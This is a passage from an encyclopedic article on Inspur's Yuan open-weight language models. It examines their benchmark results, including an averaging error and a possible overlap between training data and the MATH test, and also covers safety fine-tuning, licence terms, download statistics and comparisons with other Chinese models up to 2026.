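M32 beats Llama 3 70B on MATH and ARC-Challenge and nearly ties with it on GSM8K, where they differ by about 4 questions out of 1,319. It is clearly behind on HumanEval, by 12 problems out of 164, and on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge. With 14 worked examples, M32's HumanEval score rose to about 78%, still below Llama's.

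Microsoft's Phi-3-mini may be the most useful comparison, because it does about as much arithmetic per token as M32. M32 scores 16 points higher on HumanEval, 10 higher on GSM8K and 11 higher on ARC-Challenge, but only 3 higher on MMLU. It also takes up more than ten times as much memory. The two models had different training data, so M32's higher scores can't be attributed entirely to its experts.

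The test conditions may have differed between models. It is unclear from the paper whether the team ran the competing models or copied published scores. The team tested M32 on a reworded version of the HumanEval problems, this time in English. For GSM8K, the team used prompts similar to those for Yuan 2.0, which may mean that M32 answered the Chinese translation.

The published averages contain a mistake. Wu and colleagues give M32 a mean of 79.15 and Llama 3 70B a mean of 79.25, and the caption lists all five tests. But those numbers are the means of the four tests other than HumanEval:

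$$\frac{92.7+55.9+72.2+95.8}{4}=79.15 \qquad \frac{93.0+50.4+80.3+93.3}{4}=79.25$$

With HumanEval included, the gap grows from 0.1 points to 1.5, and M32 falls behind DeepSeek-V2 as well. But the correction also widens M32's lead over Mixtral 8×22B, from 6.8 points to 11.3.

M32 still looks efficient after the correction, since scoring 1.5 points below Llama 3 70B is a small deficit for a model that does a nineteenth of the arithmetic. The team measures efficiency as average accuracy divided by GFLOPs per token, which gives 10.69 for M32 and 0.57 for Llama 3 70B. Correcting the average lowers M32's figure only to 10.57. But this ratio is a poor measure because it favors small models almost regardless of quality. Llama 3 8B scores 4.00, seven times as much as the far more capable 70B version.

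### Possible overlap with the MATH test

M32's best result against larger models, on the MATH benchmark, is also the most open to doubt, because the model may have been trained on the test problems. Wu and colleagues list "Competition Math" among the mathematics sources for Yuan 2.0's pretraining, citing the paper that introduced MATH, and M32 reuses all of Yuan 2.0's mathematics data. MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, each with a full solution, and neither Yuan paper specifies which ones the team used.

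The training problems would only have trained M32 on the style of the test, but if the test problems were included, M32 may have been trained on the answers. Another of its sources, the first version of proof-pile, contains only the training problems, so that source should not be a concern. The team took a precaution with the college entrance exam for Yuan 2.0, but it reports no check for overlap between M32's training data and any of the five tests.

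M32's lead over Llama 3 70B on MATH amounts to 275 of the 5,000 test problems, and memorising some of the answers could produce a lead of that size. On the other four tests, M32 averages 83.8% and Llama 3 70B averages 87.1%. Without MATH, M32 would still be impressive for the amount of computation it uses, but it would no longer nearly match the larger model.

### Safety training

In Yuan 2.0's fine-tuning, 5.38% of the chat data showed how to respond to improper questions. For M32, Wu and colleagues added a safety dataset in Chinese and English. They took only the questions from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with human judgements of the answers. They made the questions more varied and had language models write new answers, so the quality of this training depends heavily on those models. The paper doesn't name them or give the size of the dataset.

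The paper includes no safety tests, so it has no figures for how often M32 refuses harmful requests, how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones, or how well it resists attempts to get around its training. In the model card, IEIT Systems warns that input instructions can easily mislead the model.

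## Licences, use and place among Chinese open-weight models up to 2026

Each Yuan 2.0 model, including M32, comes with two licences. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, covers the code and lets anyone use, change and sell it for any purpose. Inspur's own Yuan 2.0 Model License Agreement covers the trained parameters. Ecosyste.ms' *Yuan 2.0 Large Language Model*, a copy of the project's page, and M32's model card, *Yuan2.0-M32*, give the same summary of this agreement, so the same terms apply to all four models.

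Commercial use needs no permission from Inspur. The terms bar using the models for any purpose that may harm "the country and society", or for any service that has not gone through a security assessment and filing. Users are solely responsible for the consequences of running, copying, distributing or modifying a model. Inspur accepts no liability for data security, "public opinion risks" or misuse.

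The condition about assessment and filing resembles China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, which require both steps from public services that could influence public opinion. But Inspur's summary has no exception for private tools or users abroad. Read literally, it would stop a German company from offering its German customers an M32 chatbot that had not been assessed and filed. Inspur probably means only services that the law already covers, though a cautious company would want written confirmation. The ban on harm is also vague. The Chinese version, in PaddleNLP's *Yuan2-2B*, a documentation page for Baidu's language toolkit, uses 国家, which can mean the state as well as the country.

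The licence labels on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, add to the confusion. Inspur's account there, IEIT-Yuan, labels the M32 parameters "apache-2.0" in both *Yuan2-M32* and *Yuan2-M32-hf*, two formats of the same model. Apache 2.0 doesn't bar any uses, so the label conflicts with the model card. An updated version of the smallest model, *Yuan2-2B-Janus-hf*, is labelled "license-yuan", but its licence file is empty. The safest course is to follow the stricter terms.

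### What Inspur released

Inspur released the fine-tuned parameters of Yuan 2.0 in all three sizes, with scripts for preparing data, pretraining, fine-tuning, running the models and repeating four of the tests. M32's release is similar, and its project page, *Yuan2.0-M32*, links to scripts for all five of its benchmarks. Neither release includes the full training data. Around May 2024, IEIT-Yuan's Hugging Face page listed nine models and no public datasets.

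"Open weights" is a more accurate term for the Yuan models than "open source", though Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025) notes that people disagree considerably about what "open source" means for AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, does not accept licences that restrict what people use a program for. Yuan's code meets this condition, but the parameters do not if the Yuan agreement applies. The initiative's definition for AI, published in October 2024, also requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Inspur's papers describe the data in some detail, but not that fully, and they leave almost a tenth of M32's mix unexplained.

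For a few months Inspur also offered to train the models on request. According to the copy of the Chinese project page at Trendshift, developers could submit a task they wanted the model to handle better. The team would collect requests on the sixth of each month, prepare the data itself and publish an improved model at the end of the month. It released three updates of the smallest model, named Janus, Februa and Mars, between January and April 2024. Mars added code generation in Java, C++ and Go, and received further training on safety and values.

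### How much people use the models

Yuan 2.0's GitHub project had 543 stars (users' bookmarks) and 65 forks (users' copies) on 20 January 2024, eight weeks after Inspur created it, according to Ecosyste.ms. A Hugging Face page from about May 2024 shows 3,600 monthly downloads for the 2.1-billion-parameter model, 2,280 for the 51.8-billion version and 2,850 for the 102.6-billion version.

The three download counts are suspiciously close. According to Inspur's figures at Trendshift, the smallest model runs on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory, while the largest needs eight 80 GB chips to run and 96 to fine-tune. Far more people can run the smallest model, so it should have had far more downloads if people were downloading the models to run them. Automated downloads may account for much of the total.

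M32 at first attracted more interest than the Yuan 2.0 models. IEIT-Yuan's page for the Hugging Face version of M32 had 60 likes by about spring 2025, while no Yuan 2.0 model had more than 8 in the 2024 listing. An undated copy of the M32 card shows only 39 downloads in a month, though M32 comes in several formats with separate counts.

Run counts on Replicate, a service that runs models online, are a better but narrow measure of actual use. IEIT-Yuan's smallest model, *yuan2.0-2b*, shows only 384 runs, or 388 on IEIT-Yuan's main Replicate page. The largest, *yuan2.0-102b*, had 36 runs in total and can no longer be run there because it has no enabled version.

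These figures exclude most Chinese users, who can also download the models from ModelScope, WiseModel and Baidu's file-sharing service. Inspur's own total of 160,000 downloads presumably includes such sites, but it is cumulative and does not measure how many people still use the models.

Yuan's unusual design may have limited its use. Hugging Face labels M32 "custom code", meaning users have to run code supplied with the model because the site's standard library does not support its architecture. Inspur adapted vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, two common programs for running models efficiently, to work with Yuan. For a single request, the TensorRT-LLM version raised the smallest model's speed from 29 to 124 tokens per second. FastChat, an open platform for chatbots, also supports Yuan 2.0, and PaddleNLP supports the smallest model. Still, someone has to update this special code whenever the surrounding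 software changes, which is a burden for a model with few users.

Inspur's model cards give only the company's own measurements of the Yuan models, with no results from independent testers such as OpenCompass or SuperCLUE. Others can check the scores using Inspur's test scripts, but repeating a test under Inspur's conditions would not show whether those conditions were fair to the competing models.

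### Chinese models of the same period

Yuan 2.0 came out in a crowded month. Alibaba's Qwen-72B, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI, also appeared in November 2023.

Inspur's licence compared well with those of other Chinese developers. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires companies to request a licence if their product has more than 100 million monthly users. 01.AI asked commercial users to submit a form, the *Yi Model Commercial License Application*, and granted the licence immediately on submission. DeepSeek's licence of October 2023, which Tencent's *开源软件信息* reproduces, allows commercial use without an application but, like Inspur's, restricts some uses.

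The table gives the developers' own figures for size and training data. The computation column is an estimate based on six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters, active / total (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training computation (10²³ operations) | Permission for commercial use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan 2.0, largest | 102.6 / 102.6 | 288 | 1.8 | Not needed |
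| Qwen-72B | 72 / 72 | 3,000 | 13 | Above 100 million users |
| DeepSeek 67B | 67 / 67 | 2,000 | 8.0 | Not needed |
| Yi-34B | 34 / 34 | 3,100 | 6.3 | By online form |
| Yuan 2.0-M32 | 3.7 / 40 | 2,000 | 0.44 | Not needed |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 / 236 | 8,100 | 10 | Not needed |
| Qwen2-72B | 72 / 72 | 7,000 | 30 | Above 100 million users |

The largest Yuan 2.0 has the most parameters of the four models from 2023 and by far the least training. Qwen-72B is 30% smaller but was trained with about seven times as much computation. DeepSeek reported 73.8% on HumanEval and 84.1% on GSM8K for the chat version of its 67-billion-parameter model, compared with Inspur's 67.1% and 76.6%. Inspur tested in Chinese and DeepSeek in English, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the gaps of about seven points are consistent with the other evidence that Inspur's model had too many parameters for the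 amount of training it received.

M32 compares well with other models of its time on efficiency. DeepSeek-V2, released the same month, took about 23 times as much computation to train, and Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, about 68 times. Both are more capable on the broader tests. Alibaba reported 86.0% on HumanEval and 82.3% on MMLU for Qwen2-72B's chat version, compared with M32's 74.4% and 72.2%. But M32 comes within two points of DeepSeek-V2's average in Inspur's own table and needs about a sixth of the memory. DeepSeek-V2 was too large for a company with only one or two large GPUs to run.

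According to Ecosyste.ms, two community lists of Chinese language models include Yuan 2.0. Such lists are meant to be complete, so inclusion is weak evidence of a model's standing.

### Yuan 3.0

Yuan3.0 Flash was released on 30 December 2025, according to its model card, *Yuan 3.0 Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025), and Yuan3.0 Ultra on 4 March 2026. Both were released under the name YuanLab.ai, and neither paper mentions Inspur. The people are largely the same, though: Xudong Zhao, Jiangang Luo and Tong Yu contributed to both models and are also authors of the Yuan 2.0 paper, and the first contributor, "Shawn Wu", is probably Shaohua Wu. The papers do not explain the new name, which appeared after the US had added the server maker to its Entity List.

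Like M32, Flash has 40 billion parameters, of which 3.7 billion are active, and 32 experts per layer, of which two run per token. In *Yuan3.0 Flash*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe 40 layers, about 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and an added vision component that lets the model read images. They kept LFA but describe how experts are chosen only as "Top-K routing", which means picking the experts with the highest scores.

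M32's Attention Router does that too, so the phrase alone does not rule it out. But neither Yuan 3.0 paper mentions the router or cites the M32 paper, while both describe LFA and cite the Yuan 2.0 paper for it. The team seems to have dropped the router, or at least stopped considering it important. This fits the router's small benefit in the original experiment.

Most of the new work in Flash concerns reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The team found that DeepSeek's reasoning models spent up to 71.6% of their tokens on further checking after they had first reached an answer. They therefore trained Flash with a reward that depends on the number of checks, $v$. For problems that the model solves at least half the time, this part of the reward is

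$$R_{\text{ver}}(v)=\begin{cases}1 & v\le 2\\ (10-v)/8 & 2<v\le 10\\ 0 & v>10\end{cases}$$

so six checks earn 0.5. The model earns separate rewards for reaching the correct answer during its working and for giving it at the end.

The method shortens answers much more than it improves their accuracy. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Flash scored 47.9% with the new reward, using 7,505 tokens per answer, and 46.4% with an ordinary length penalty, using 13,781. The paper's headline gain of 52% is the relative increase from 31.5%, the model's score before any of this training, to 47.9%.

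The model card goes further and claims that Flash matches the reasoning accuracy of models with 235 and 671 billion parameters. The team's own results contradict this. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 91.4% on AIME 2024 and 81.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Flash scored 47.6% and 47.4%. Flash is much closer on HumanEval (95.6% against 96.9%) and MMLU (83.7% against 88.7%). It also clearly improves on M32, which has the same number of parameters and scored 72.2% on MMLU.

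Ultra is about 25 times as large as Flash. It began training with 1,515 billion parameters and finished with 1,010 billion, of which 68.8 billion are active. The reduction comes from deleting experts that the router rarely uses. According to the model card, *Yuan3.0 Ultra Multimodal Foundation Large Language Model* (2026), the busiest expert can process nearly 500 times as many tokens as the least busy in the stable phase of training.

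Once the loads had settled, the team ranked each layer's experts by load and marked the least busy ones that together handled up to 10% of the work. They then deleted any marked expert whose load was below 40% of the average in the middle layers, or 20% in the outer ones. With 64 experts in a layer, an average expert does about 1.6% of the work, so the cutoff in a middle layer is about 0.6%. In a trial on a smaller model, this kind of pruning removed a quarter of the parameters and slightly lowered the test loss, from 1.661 to 1.653.

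For Ultra, deleting experts and spreading the rest more evenly over the chips made training 49% faster. A standard penalty for uneven loads made it 30% faster without deleting any experts, but in the smaller trials a penalty that strong increased the test loss.

The team compared Ultra with leading models from several companies in *YUAN3.0 ULTRA*:

| Test | Task | Ultra | Best competitor listed |
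| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docmatix | Questions on multi-page documents | 67.4 | 56.8 (GPT-4o) |
| ChatRAG | Questions on retrieved text | 68.2 | 53.6 (Kimi K2.5) |
| SummEval | Summaries | 62.8 | 59.3 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| MMTab | Tables | 62.3 | 66.2 (Kimi K2.5) |
| Spider 1.0 | Database queries | 83.9 | 82.7 (Kimi K2.5) |
| BIRD | Harder database queries | 39.2 | 43.5 (Kimi K2.5) |
| BFCL V3 | Use of software tools | 67.8 | 78.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
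| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 97.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 71.9 | 85.2 (Qwen3.5) |

Ultra does best at the office tasks its developers built it for, but it scored lowest on all six general tests in the paper's comparison with Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. On MMLU-Pro, it scored almost 12 points below Kimi K2.5's 83.5%.

Even the office results need some caution. On Docmatix, GPT-5.2 scored 48.4%, well below the much older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 35.3%. Newer models are unlikely to understand documents so much worse, so the test probably favours answers in a particular form that Ultra learned in training. Ultra's lead in summarization similarly comes mostly from using the same words as the reference summaries. It scored 41.0 for matching word pairs, while no competitor exceeded 11.9. For factual consistency it scored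 45.4, far below DeepSeek-V3's 68.2.

Like the Yuan 2.0 agreement, the Yuan 3.0 agreement allows commercial use without permission and bans harmful uses and services that have not been assessed. It covers the code as well as the parameters, whereas Yuan 2.0's code was under Apache 2.0.

### Chinese open-weight models in late 2026

Other Chinese developers have moved towards simpler licences. Alibaba Cloud's list of licence terms, *开源模型协议条款说明*, puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash under the MIT licence, which is short and bars no uses, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had DeepSeek's own licence. Ultra's trillion parameters no longer set it apart, because the largest models are now around the same size. Tencent's Hy4-preview has 780 billion parameters and uses a form of attention that DeepSeek introduced, according to *Hy4-preview GGUF*, a set of compressed versions from an outside developer, qtum. Such borrowing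 makes it easier for common software to support a new model, but Yuan's LFA still needs its own code. An undated copy of Ultra's model card shows 41 downloads in a month.
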